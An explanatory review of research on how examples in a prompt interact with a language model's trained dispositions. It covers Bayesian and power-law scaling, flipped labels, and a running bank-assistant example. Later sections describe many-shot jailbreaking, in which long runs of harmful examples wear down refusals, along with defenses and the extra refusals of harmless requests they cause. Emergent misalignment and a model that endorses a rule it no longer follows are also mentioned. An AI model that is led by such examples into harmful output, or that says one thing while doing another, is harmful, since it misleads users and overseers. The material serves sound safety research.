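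| Labels in the demonstrations | What the model can use | Effect of larger models and more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Recognition and learning | Best accuracy overall |
| Random | Recognition only | Almost none |
| Arbitrary symbols, paired consistently | Mostly learning | Large improvement |

Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, was capable of recognition, scoring about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labeled demonstrations. Learning depended more on model size. When arbitrary symbols replaced the labels, small models did about equally badly however many demonstrations they had, while the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to match their accuracy with ordinary labels. This suggests that random labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments partly because most of their models were fairly small.

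The two abilities can also compete. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured both during pre-training and found that the more strongly the two abilities competed, the worse the model was at in-context learning.

Learning and recognition may differ less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model connects the new labels to concepts it already has. A model that can tell positive reviews from negative ones only has to find out which of two symbols stands for which, and one clear demonstration could settle that. A house rule about overdraft complaints might be nearly as easy, because the model already knows what such a complaint is and only has to connect it with a branch. A rule that depends on a distinction the model has never made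 would be much harder.

### Two features that predict equally well

If a model's prior decides between rules that fit equally well, researchers can measure that prior by giving the model examples that fit several rules and seeing which rule it follows. Si and colleagues did this in January 2023 with two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the post-trained text-davinci-002. OpenAI has since replaced both, so the percentages are out of date, but the method would work on any model.

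Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight with each label. As with the movie and restaurant reviews in the first section, two features predicted the label equally well in the demonstrations but predicted different labels in the 1,200 test cases. One was the standard feature for the dataset, such as whether a review was positive. The other could be the text's topic, its length, or whether it ended in an exclamation mark. The researchers counted how often the model's answers followed each feature.

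The base model and the post-trained model both strongly preferred sentiment to any other rule that fit the examples. When the rule for labeling comments could be either toxicity or mention of a particular group, neither model had a clear preference. The models differed on tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The base model tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while the post-trained model used the meaning. Post-training may have included similar tasks, which would have changed the model's prior.

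Si and colleagues then tried to get the models to use the alternative feature. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful ones, added an instruction describing the feature, or added a short explanation to each demonstration. For comparison, they also replaced half of the demonstrations with cases whose labels only the alternative feature could explain. The table shows the share of answers that followed the alternative feature, averaged over all datasets.

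| Change to the prompt | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 31% |
| Meaningful labels | 63% | 55% |
| Instruction | 45% | 55% |
| Explanations | 61% | 64% |
| Half the demonstrations unambiguous | 66% | 52% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with ideal Bayesian inference. Suppose each unambiguous demonstration is nine times as probable under the rule it fits as under the rival rule, which allows for some mistaken labels. Eight of them multiply the odds in favor of the rule they fit by $9^8$, or about 43 million. An ideal Bayesian model that still gave the two rules roughly equal probability would need prior odds of about 43 million to one against that rule. It seems more likely that the model made poor use of the evidence.

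Results also varied widely between features, which the averages don't show. When the post-trained model had to classify sentence pairs by whether they came from government documents or fiction, meaningful labels raised the share from 29% to over 95%. When the feature was whether the sentences shared words, the same change lowered the share from 39% to 36%. Word overlap is an unusual thing to ask about, and the model may not have been able to judge it reliably. A label like "fiction" names a familiar category, so the large gain there again looks like recognition.

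### Identical demonstrations, different values

Developers can deliberately change the prior through training, and one experiment tried to show this for values. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on different documents. One copy's documents attributed a taste for certain cheeses to a concern for affordability, and the other's attributed it to support for American culture. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents tended to favor cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the copy trained on the American culture documents took more pro-American positions on politics.

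This was training, not prompting, since both the documents and the conversations changed the models' weights. The cheese conversations fit both values, so something else had to determine which one the models adopted, and the documents apparently did. The same logic applies to examples in a prompt, but we can't infer that documents placed in a prompt would have the same effect, or how large it would be.

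The result has also turned out to be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, approximately repeated the experiment on six models. They point out that the documents might make a model more pro-American without the cheese conversations doing anything. To separate the two, they calculated

$$[T(\text{both})-T(\text{cheese only})]-[T(\text{documents only})-T(\text{neither})]$$

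where $T$ measures how strongly the model shows the value. A positive result means the documents made more difference when the cheese conversations followed them. Of the twelve combinations of model and value, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no significant effect. Llama had the largest effect for American values (0.160) and none for affordability. In three models, the American documents produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them. Each figure comes from a single training run, and not all of the original data was available, but the selection effect is evidently much less dependable than the first result suggested.

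Baines and colleagues also built a cleaner test, in which a model assigns crews to trading ships in an invented world. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. In later cases where the charter favored a more expensive crew, the large model GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read the documents about choosing by price.

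The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that supported the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the other model's share of cheapest choices fell to 46%. This is less surprising in terms of log-odds, because the 8,028 ambiguous demonstrations contribute zero bits each and the 164 clear ones supply all the evidence. The altered charter model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, which is more worrying for anyone who tests a model by asking it questions.

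### Inferring a goal from what someone does

Long before people tried to align language models with prompts, researchers met the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. They describe the agent's goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The agent's behavior also depends on how it chooses actions given that goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this way of choosing a planner, which may be rational, biased or completely irrational.

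Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behavior if you pick the right planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply produce the observed behavior whatever the reward. For instance, at least three accounts fit the assistant in the bank's demonstrations:

- It wants to be honest and chooses well.
- It wants to deceive customers and always picks the worst way of doing so.
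- It wants nothing and discloses commissions out of habit.

Seeing the assistant in more situations would not help, since each account can accommodate whatever it does next.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity is not a reason to prefer the honest assistant over the other two accounts. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the would-be deceiver is about as simple as the honest assistant. The creature of habit is probably simpler than either, because its goal is empty and its planner is just a record of what it does. One could pick a programming language in which the honest account is the shortest, but that would be like choosing "green" over "grue" as a starting word. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions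 about goals or rationality that observation alone can't supply.

People evidently have such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. A language model trained on what people write might well pick them up. That would explain why a model that reads the bank's demonstrations could favor honesty over incompetent deceit. The assumptions would help little in choosing between honesty and obedience to the law, because both are ordinary motives.

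Assuming that the agent is competent does not settle everything either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what remains uncertain even with unlimited data. One well-known case is potential shaping, which changes a reward function $R$ to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here an action $a$ takes the agent from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, and $\Phi$ assigns a number to each situation. The agent in effect gains a bonus on entering a situation and loses it on leaving, so its best course of action stays the same. Demonstrations of that course therefore fit $R$ and $R'$ equally well.

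This ambiguity is harmless if the aim is only to choose good actions. Skalse and colleagues make the point general. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function produces, and $g(R)$ the result someone wants to compute from it. The data is sufficient if

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\implies g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

That is, any two reward functions that produce the same data must also give the same result. The bank's demonstrations therefore have to exclude every plausible rule that would make the assistant behave differently with some future customer, but they don't have to identify its rule completely. If nobody ever asked about rival banks, it wouldn't matter whether the assistant was honest or merely law-abiding.

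A reward for something that can't happen has no effect on behavior, so demonstrations reveal nothing about it. This is a problem because a model's uses change. If the bank later lets its assistant move customers' money, rules that had led to the same behavior could lead to different behavior.

### When demonstrations contradict each other

Real demonstrations often contain mistakes, and a good learner should discount an example that doesn't fit the rest. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested whether four open models of up to 8 billion weights do this. One task was to work out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stood for, and the other was to learn invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". Without demonstrations, the models did no better than chance on either task, so they couldn't rely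 on what they already knew.

Changing one demonstration to follow a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight demonstrations were correct. If the two rules started out equally likely and each demonstration multiplied the odds of its own rule by nine, seven demonstrations against one would favor the correct rule by more than 500,000 to 1.

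In the arithmetic task, when the altered demonstration turned a right answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the altered rule 81% of the time. The altered demonstration's position in the prompt also mattered, although an ideal learner would treat all positions alike.

Jiao and colleagues then used linear probes to look inside the models. They found traces of both rules in the early and middle layers, but a preference between them only in the late layers. Certain early attention heads gave too much weight to particular positions, and certain late heads shifted toward the minority rule. Disabling a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%, so the models seem to have represented the right rule without applying it.

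Together with Si and colleagues' result, this suggests that the rule a model adopts doesn't depend only on how many demonstrations support it. Eight clear demonstrations could fail to overcome a strong preference, and a single bad one could do a lot of damage when the model had no preference to begin with. Larger models may be better at following the correct demonstrations despite a mistaken one, but a bank that copied its demonstrations from real conversations would still be wise to check every one.

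### Preferences that leave a question open

When nothing in the prompt settles a question, a model could point this out instead of choosing a rule. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model with 120 billion parameters on explicitly stated preferences, which settled some questions but not others. If someone prefers apples to pears and pears to plums, they presumably prefer apples to plums. But those preferences don't determine whether they would rather have one apple or a basket of pears and plums.

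The models did much worse on the questions without an answer, and in several settings got almost none of them right. On questions like the one about the basket, all four models nearly always chose the collection with the single best item, even when the alternative had twenty items. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. The gap hardly changed when the researchers gave credit for answers that did mention it.

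Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an option made the models more likely to identify when information was missing, but Claude sometimes chose it even when the preferences were enough to decide. A model therefore can't be relied on to report a gap in the demonstrations.

In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether models extend a preference far enough. They invented 100 users, each with ten preferences that came up in earlier conversations and three more that one could reasonably infer from those. For instance, a user who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics might also want eco-friendly cleaning products. All seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored lower on the inferred preferences than on the original ones.

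Adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's past preferences improved scores. With the reminder, five of the models scored higher on the inferred preferences than they had on the original ones without it. The reminder adds no information about what the user likes, so at least part of the problem for those models was that they did not apply the preference. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but their scores on the inferred preferences stayed below their scores on the original ones without the reminder.

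Hosseini and colleagues count it as an error to assume a preference that the user's statements don't imply. Guo and colleagues apply nearly the opposite standard and count it as an error when a model doesn't make such an assumption. GPT-4.1, another language model, generated the inferences in the benchmark, but someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics may not care what is in their floor cleaner. Whether a model should extend a preference or ask first depends partly on how much harm a wrong guess would do. Recommending the wrong floor cleaner does little harm, but the bank would presumably want its assistant to ask before assuming that a customer who took risks with her savings would also take them with her pension.

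## Why can many examples override what training instilled?

In the previous section, the prior mostly determined which rule the model followed when several fit the demonstrations equally well. The prior can also conflict with the demonstrations. Suppose post-training has trained the bank's assistant to end every answer with advice to see a financial adviser. The bank doesn't want this when a customer only asks what an overdraft is, so its prompt shows the assistant answering simple questions without the advice. A handful of demonstrations may not change this behavior, but several dozen often will.

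Many-shot prompting means including dozens to thousands of demonstrations in a prompt. It can override what training instilled because evidence from the demonstrations accumulates, while the strength of the trained disposition stays the same.

### Each example multiplies the odds

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, worked out how quickly this should happen if a model updates by Bayes' theorem. In the simplest case there are two candidate behaviors, the demonstrated one and the trained one, with prior probabilities $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$. Each demonstration has probability $P^+$ under the demonstrated behavior and $P^-$ under the trained one. It therefore multiplies the odds by $P^+/P^-$, and after $n$ demonstrations the odds are

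$$\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^n$$

If $P^+$ is 0.9 and $P^-$ is 0.5, each demonstration multiplies the odds of the demonstrated behavior by 1.8. If those odds start at 1 to 1,000, the behavior becomes as probable as the alternative when $1.8^n=1{,}000$, which takes about 12 demonstrations. If they start at 1 to 1,000,000, it takes about 24. So even a large change to the model, one that makes a behavior a thousand times less probable, can add only about 12 demonstrations to the number needed to bring the behavior back.

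The probability that the next response fits the demonstrations is an average of $P^+$ and $P^-$, weighted by how probable each behavior has become:

$$\frac{(P^+)^{n+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{n+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^n\rho^+ + (P^-)^n\rho^-}$$

With the same numbers and starting odds of 1 to 1,000, this probability is 50% without demonstrations, 51% after six, 71% after 12 and 89% after 18. Each demonstration adds the same amount to the log-odds, about 0.85 bits, but the first six hardly change the probability. A bank that stopped after six would wrongly conclude that demonstrations don't work.

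The derivation treats all demonstrations as identical and independent. Real demonstrations vary in length and in how much they reveal, so Arora and colleagues replace $n$ with $Kn$, where $K$ measures how much the model learns from each demonstration. If $K$ is 0.5, overcoming odds of 1 to 1,000 takes about 24 demonstrations instead of 12.

### Tests on toy models and real ones

Arora and colleagues first tested the Bayesian law on small transformers trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial text, which comes from five hidden Markov models. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as expected, since the training text drew equally on all five models. The researchers also fitted three other curves, including a power law. When they used only the first 5% of the data to predict the rest, the Bayesian law had the smallest average error (0.049, against 0.062 for the next best).

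The researchers then continued training on text from just one of the sources. A small amount of this post-training moved the prior strongly towards that source, but the models could still predict text from the other four once the prompt had shown enough of it. With more training, they also got worse at predicting text from those four. Larger models needed more training before the prior shifted. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, did more damage and even made the models worse at predicting text from the favored source.

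The real models were seven post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The tests included reasoning questions, personality questionnaires and harmful requests. On these models, the four curves fit about equally well, and a logistic curve did slightly but significantly better than the Bayesian law, so Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. Their law's advantage is that its parameters have a meaning, so it can show what training changed.

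They used it to compare the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training had lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviors, but with enough examples the posterior probability still leveled off near its maximum in both versions. Post-training had made the behaviors less likely to appear without examples but had done little to stop the model from learning them from a prompt. This is the most important result in the paper, though it comes from one pair of fairly small models.

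### When later examples count for less

Bigelow and colleagues start from the same sum of prior and evidence, but they let each new demonstration count for less than the one before. Earlier work had found that a model's predictions improve with the number of demonstrations according to a power law. If the $n$-th demonstration adds $An^{-\alpha}$ to the log-odds, the total after $N$ demonstrations is about

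$$\frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The complete formula, with natural logarithms, is

$$\text{log-odds}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+am$$

Here $b$ is the prior log-odds, $\gamma$ is how strongly the model responds to demonstrations, and $\alpha$ is how quickly their effect diminishes. The last term describes activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations to push it towards a behavior. Researchers find the vector by subtracting the average activations on prompts that don't show the behavior from the average on prompts that do. The steering strength is $m$, and $a$ is the effect of each unit of strength. Steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change to the prior.

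Suppose there is no steering, $\gamma$ is 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The log-odds of the demonstrated behavior then rise with the square root of the number of demonstrations. The table shows the probability of that behavior for two trained dispositions, one twice as strong as the other on the log scale.

| Demonstrations | $b=-6$ | $b=-12$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.0006% |
| 16 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 36 | 50% | 0.2% |
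| 64 | 88% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 98% | 12% |
| 144 | 99.8% | 50% |

Each column follows an S-shaped curve. Raising the log-odds from −6 to −5 increases the probability by less than half a percentage point, while raising them from 0 to 1 increases it from 50% to 73%. The change can therefore look sudden even when the evidence grows steadily or, as in this example, at a slowing rate. The first demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds, and the 37th adds only 0.08.

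The crossover point $N^*$ is the number of demonstrations at which the two behaviors are equally probable. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

$$N^*=\left[-\frac{b+am}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The number of demonstrations needed is 36 for $b=-6$ and 144 for $b=-12$. Doubling the strength of the disposition therefore quadruples the number, whereas under Arora and colleagues' law the number would only double. When $b=-6$, steering that adds 3 to the log-odds lowers the number from 36 to 9, and steering that subtracts 3 raises it to 81.

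Training is harder to override when each demonstration adds less evidence than the last, but perhaps not by as much as one might hope. A model with a disposition of −12 would show the behavior about six times in a million, and 144 short demonstrations would still bring it to even odds. Many current models accept much longer prompts than that.

### Predicting when a model changes its answers

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that post-training normally suppresses, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. The model read up to 128 answers that fit the persona, then answered yes or no to whether it would make a certain statement. They fitted the formula to results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's average answers at others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities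 and 0.97 for the crossover points.

Qwen and Gemma models of similar size gave similar results. The formula also fit Llama 3.1 70B ($r=0.98$), which began to match the personas after only a few examples. A larger model may learn from demonstrations faster, so it is not necessarily harder to override.

Another test used sentences about finance labeled positive, neutral or negative, but with the labels' meanings rearranged. The model had to learn from the demonstrations that, for instance, good news was now labeled "negative". The correlation was 0.96, but the model needed many more examples than it did with the personas. Bigelow and colleagues took this task from Agarwal and colleagues' work on many-shot learning.

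These correlations are a little less impressive than they look. The researchers tested the formula on new steering strengths, but they had already fitted it to the same numbers of demonstrations at other strengths, which makes prediction easier. They also chose personas that they expected a model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples. The predictions are for averages over many prompts, so they can't be used to tell when a particular prompt will change the model's behavior.

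Most of the models were small, and every test except the one with rearranged labels involved a choice between two words. An assistant that writes its own answers can partly follow the demonstrations, for example by keeping the advice to see an adviser but shortening it, so it's not obvious what would count as the crossover point.

### The same change as a vote

The kernel average gives a simpler picture, in which many weakly similar demonstrations outvote a fixed default. Suppose the trained disposition has a weight of $w_0$ and each of $n$ demonstrations has a weight of $w$. The demonstrated behavior then gets a share of

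$$\frac{nw}{nw+w_0}=\frac{n}{n+n_0},\qquad n_0=\frac{w_0}{w}$$

If the default behavior has as much weight as 30 demonstrations, 30 demonstrations give the demonstrated behavior half of the total weight, 90 give it three quarters, and 270 give it 90%. The demonstrations don't have to be very similar to the new question, but if they were less similar and each had half the weight, it would take twice as many.

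Voting adds the weights of the demonstrations, while Bayesian updating multiplies their evidence, so the two accounts can give very different estimates of how many demonstrations are needed. If the default has a thousand times the weight of one demonstration, voting takes 1,000 demonstrations to reach even odds. Under the Bayesian law, 12 were enough to overcome odds of 1 to 1,000. With $n$ demonstrations, the log-odds grow with $\log n$ under voting and with $n$ under the Bayesian law. Bigelow and colleagues' formula gives a growth rate between the two.

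It is harder than one might expect to tell which is right from data. Apart from constants that stretch and shift it, the logistic curve in Arora and colleagues' comparison is

$$\frac{1}{1+(n/n_0)^{-s}}$$

When $s$ is 1, this equals the share of the vote above. The logistic curve fit the real models at least as well as the Bayesian law did, so the Bayesian law's good fit doesn't rule out a process closer to voting.

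### Does the old preference ever disappear?

Both accounts imply that enough demonstrations can overcome any preference if the model gives the new behavior some initial probability and gives some weight to the demonstrations. Flipped labels are a good test of this because the demonstrations contradict what the model learned in training.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 demonstrations per label with the labels swapped, on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They scored answers by the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would do worse than chance. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%; reversing all its answers would have brought it to 9.7%. Smaller models hardly changed, and the original GPT-3 models dropped only to about chance. *Why Larger Language Models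 Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) also found that swapped labels affected larger models more, in both chat models and models without instruction tuning.

Wei and colleagues then compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had undergone instruction tuning, which is post-training on tasks phrased as instructions. With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but the tuned models never did clearly worse than chance. Yet the tuned models were better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning had made the models rely more on a label's ordinary meaning without making them worse at learning from examples in general. This fits Arora and colleagues' conclusion fairly well.

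Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, are more skeptical. They tested LLaMA and Falcon models with every number of demonstrations that would fit in the prompt, and recorded the models' probabilities as well as their answers. The models could learn something new, such as how to tell apart private messages written by two of the researchers. They could also follow flipped labels much better than chance. But their certainty leveled off lower than with ordinary labels, and more demonstrations looked unlikely to close the gap. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first, but made no difference once there were many demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues concluded that preferences from pre-training have a lasting effect.

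The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wei and colleagues counted answers, and a model that gives the flipped label a 60% probability every time will always answer with it. Kossen and colleagues would still count the model's low certainty as a failure to adapt fully.

The old preference may not be what causes the low certainty, though. In Arora and colleagues' law, the effect of the prior eventually vanishes, and the probability levels off at $P^+$. A low plateau would then mean that the model is unsure how to apply the flipped rule, even after accepting it as correct. The models may also have still been learning, but so slowly that the curve looked flat. Kossen and colleagues couldn't check this by adding demonstrations, because their prompts were already full. Bigelow and colleagues found that rearranged labels can be learned but take many more examples, which is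 consistent with slow learning.

Later results are mixed as well:

- *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Models that had only demonstrations did very badly, while fine-tuned models did much better.
- *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small language models can't flip their labels.
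- *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn flipped labels to some extent on certain tasks, including two with only about 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights.
- *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports, as its title suggests, that demonstrations can help models that interpret images. It used up to 32 demonstrations and models with up to 235 billion weights.

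How well demonstrations work against a preference therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the size of the model. Swapping "yes" and "no" may be unusually hard because the words are so common and their meanings so fixed. The habit of recommending a financial adviser is probably easier to override, because dropping the recommendation doesn't require the model to use any word in a new sense, and its training data will have included plenty of answers without one.

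Kossen and colleagues also flipped the labels partway through a prompt. After equal numbers of ordinary and flipped demonstrations, the models leaned towards whichever kind had come last. Neither a simple vote nor the Bayesian law can explain this, since both depend only on the number of demonstrations of each kind. For the bank, this means demonstrations at the start of the prompt could lose influence during a long conversation in which the assistant has returned to its old habit a few times. Kossen and colleagues warn that later user input could easily overcome alignment by prompt.

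Some of the benefit of a long prompt comes from the problems it shows rather than the responses. According to *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues found that a list of problems without solutions can substantially improve a model's performance. The problems may help the model recognize a task it already knows. Task recognition can't explain how models learn flipped labels, because the problems alone would point to the ordinary labels. Still, a gain from many-shot prompting doesn't prove that the model learned from the responses.

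### Why training tends to change only the prior

The mathematics of post-training suggests why it might leave learning from examples alone. A common method rewards good responses and penalizes the model for moving too far from the base model. As Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain, the ideal result for a prompt $x$ and response $y$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

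where $r$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Comparing two responses and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2\mid x)}+\beta\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]$$

The prompt $x$ includes any demonstrations, so they affect the first term on the right exactly as they would in the base model. If the difference in reward doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, training only adds a constant. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, it changes $b$ but not $\gamma$ or $\alpha$. A base model with $b=-6$ might end up with $b=-12$, which would move the crossover point from 36 to 144 demonstrations without removing it.

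Real training only approximates this ideal, and it can't be relied on to do so for prompts unlike those used in training. Still, *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in small transformers that learned simple and more complex rules from examples. Further training made the models slower to adopt the complex rules. The training data had changed the prior, and the training method had changed how confident the predictions were. But the researchers could still decode the lost response from the models and largely recover it.

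Stronger training toward one view can make a model worse at taking the opposite view when instructed to. Dierking and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to take one side in everyday decisions that involve cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. When instructed to answer from the other side, the models did well at first but got worse as training continued, mostly because they could no longer tell which answer expressed that view. They seldom refused. Training them just to recognize the two views restored much of the lost ability and mostly left their default answers unchanged.

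This experiment used instructions instead of demonstrations, and its training was deliberately more one-sided than an ordinary assistant's. But a model that can't recognize a collectivist answer would presumably learn little from seeing 50 of them. In that case, training would have lowered $\gamma$ as well as $b$.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared ordinary pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned models were worse at tasks that depend heavily on adapting to the prompt, though demonstrations could still bring out their general abilities. Arora and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems right for moderate post-training and some kinds of behavior, but it doesn't always hold.

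### What a defense would have to change

Developers also care about this because demonstrations can override dispositions they want to keep. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that long runs of bad examples can make a model less likely to refuse, and that the effect follows a power law up to hundreds of examples.

A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The starting height of the line depends mostly on the prior, and its slope shows how quickly the model learns from the examples. Training that only moves the line up or down delays the crossover, while training that flattens it can delay the crossover much longer or prevent it. Bigelow and colleagues' formula shows how much the choice matters, again with made-up numbers:

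| What training changes | Crossover point $N^*$ |
|---|---|
| Nothing ($b=-6$, $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$) | 36 |
| Doubles the prior disposition ($b=-12$) | 144 |
| Halves the response to examples ($\gamma=0.5$) | 144 |
| Cuts the response to a tenth ($\gamma=0.1$) | 3,600 |
| Makes examples lose force faster ($\alpha=0.75$) | 1,296 |

One way to lower $\gamma$ is to train the model on prompts in which bad examples come before a good response. In Bayesian terms, this training makes bad examples nearly as probable under the trained, well-behaved disposition as under the bad one. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the examples provide little evidence for the bad disposition.

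Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and about 4,000 training examples, which also included normal conversations. Anil and colleagues had found that fine-tuning changed the height of the line but not its slope, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery found that it flattened the slope substantially. They attribute this to a wider range of attacks in their training data. In a test with 48 examples of an assistant insulting the user, the original model replied appropriately 3% or 4% of the time, depending on which language model judged the replies. The fine-tuned model did so at least 97% of the time.

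On one of their four datasets, the examples still had some effect after fine-tuning, and the researchers estimated that a prompt about four times longer than the model could read might overcome the training. They couldn't test this, and they tried only one small model. But their result does show that training can change the slope.

### Do defenses make examples less useful?

If a defense lowered $\gamma$ for all behavior, the bank's demonstrations would stop working too. Ackerman and Panickssery tried to prevent this by including number sequences in the training data that the model could continue only by learning from examples. They then tested the model on a different task, labeling each digit in a sequence as odd or even without instructions. This is much easier than the parity rule discussed earlier, because each label depends on only one digit. The fine-tuned model did about as well as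 the original and was less likely to refuse harmless requests.

Fine-tuning made the model's replies worse in long, friendly conversations, though neither model said anything inappropriate. When two language models compared the replies, they chose the original model's between 52% and 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's between 18% and 23%. The fine-tuned model had lost some of its usual explanatory style. The researchers think a larger and more varied set of normal conversations would fix this.

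The digit task doesn't cover the case that matters most to the bank, in which demonstrations contradict the model's training, because the model had not been trained to avoid labeling digits. A defense could preserve the model's ability to learn tasks like this one and still make it ignore demonstrations that go against a harmless habit. Checking for this would require testing the defended model on demonstrations that contradict its training for a legitimate reason, such as answers that leave out an unnecessary warning.

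Other defenses have had clearer drawbacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested a training method called MUSE on Llama 3.1 8B. After the training, the model refused 28% of harmless requests in one test, up from 9%, and 17% in another, up from 8%. Its average score on seven benchmarks of general ability and long-text comprehension fell from 33.9 to 32.1.

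Their own method adds one fixed example of a refusal to the end of the input, without changing the weights. It worked better than MUSE. Refusals on harmless requests rose by less than half a percentage point on Llama, and the average benchmark score fell only to 33.6. The same example did little at the start of the prompt. A single demonstration in the right place can evidently outweigh dozens, which is further evidence against the idea that models merely count them. The benchmarks don't show whether the added refusal would interfere with a company's own demonstrations.

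### How much have newer models changed?

Chen and colleagues also compared models as the number of harmful examples grew from 32 to 256. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 resisted much better than Llama 3.1 8B, which at its worst gave harmful responses to 63.5% of requests. But their rates of harmful responses still rose with more examples, to 10.7% and 12.1%. These two models probably start from a stronger disposition to refuse, respond less to the examples, or both, but we can't determine which from the rates alone.

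Both models are from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may well resist better. But greater ability may not make them more resistant, since Llama 3.1 70B adopted personas after fewer examples than the 8B version. A model that learns more from each demonstration is more useful to the bank, but it is also easier to mislead unless it has been trained to recognize which demonstrations to disregard.

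For a harmless habit, the bank can measure the effect by testing its assistant with 0, 8, 32 and 128 demonstrations and recording how often the assistant recommends seeing an adviser. If the rate is still high at 32 but has started to fall, more demonstrations may be worth trying. The bank should also repeat the test late in a long conversation, when its demonstrations are no longer the most recent examples in the prompt.

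## When do examples change behavior on unrelated questions?

In some models, eight example answers about money greatly change the model's answers about friendship or philosophy. If a model retrieved demonstrations by topic, these examples should hardly affect its answer, because they have little in common with the new question and the trained disposition should outweigh them.

Researchers first noticed a similar effect in training. Models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people, although the code had nothing to do with that. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that goes against what the developers intended. Afonin and colleagues later produced the effect with examples in a prompt.

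### The same answers as demonstrations and as documents

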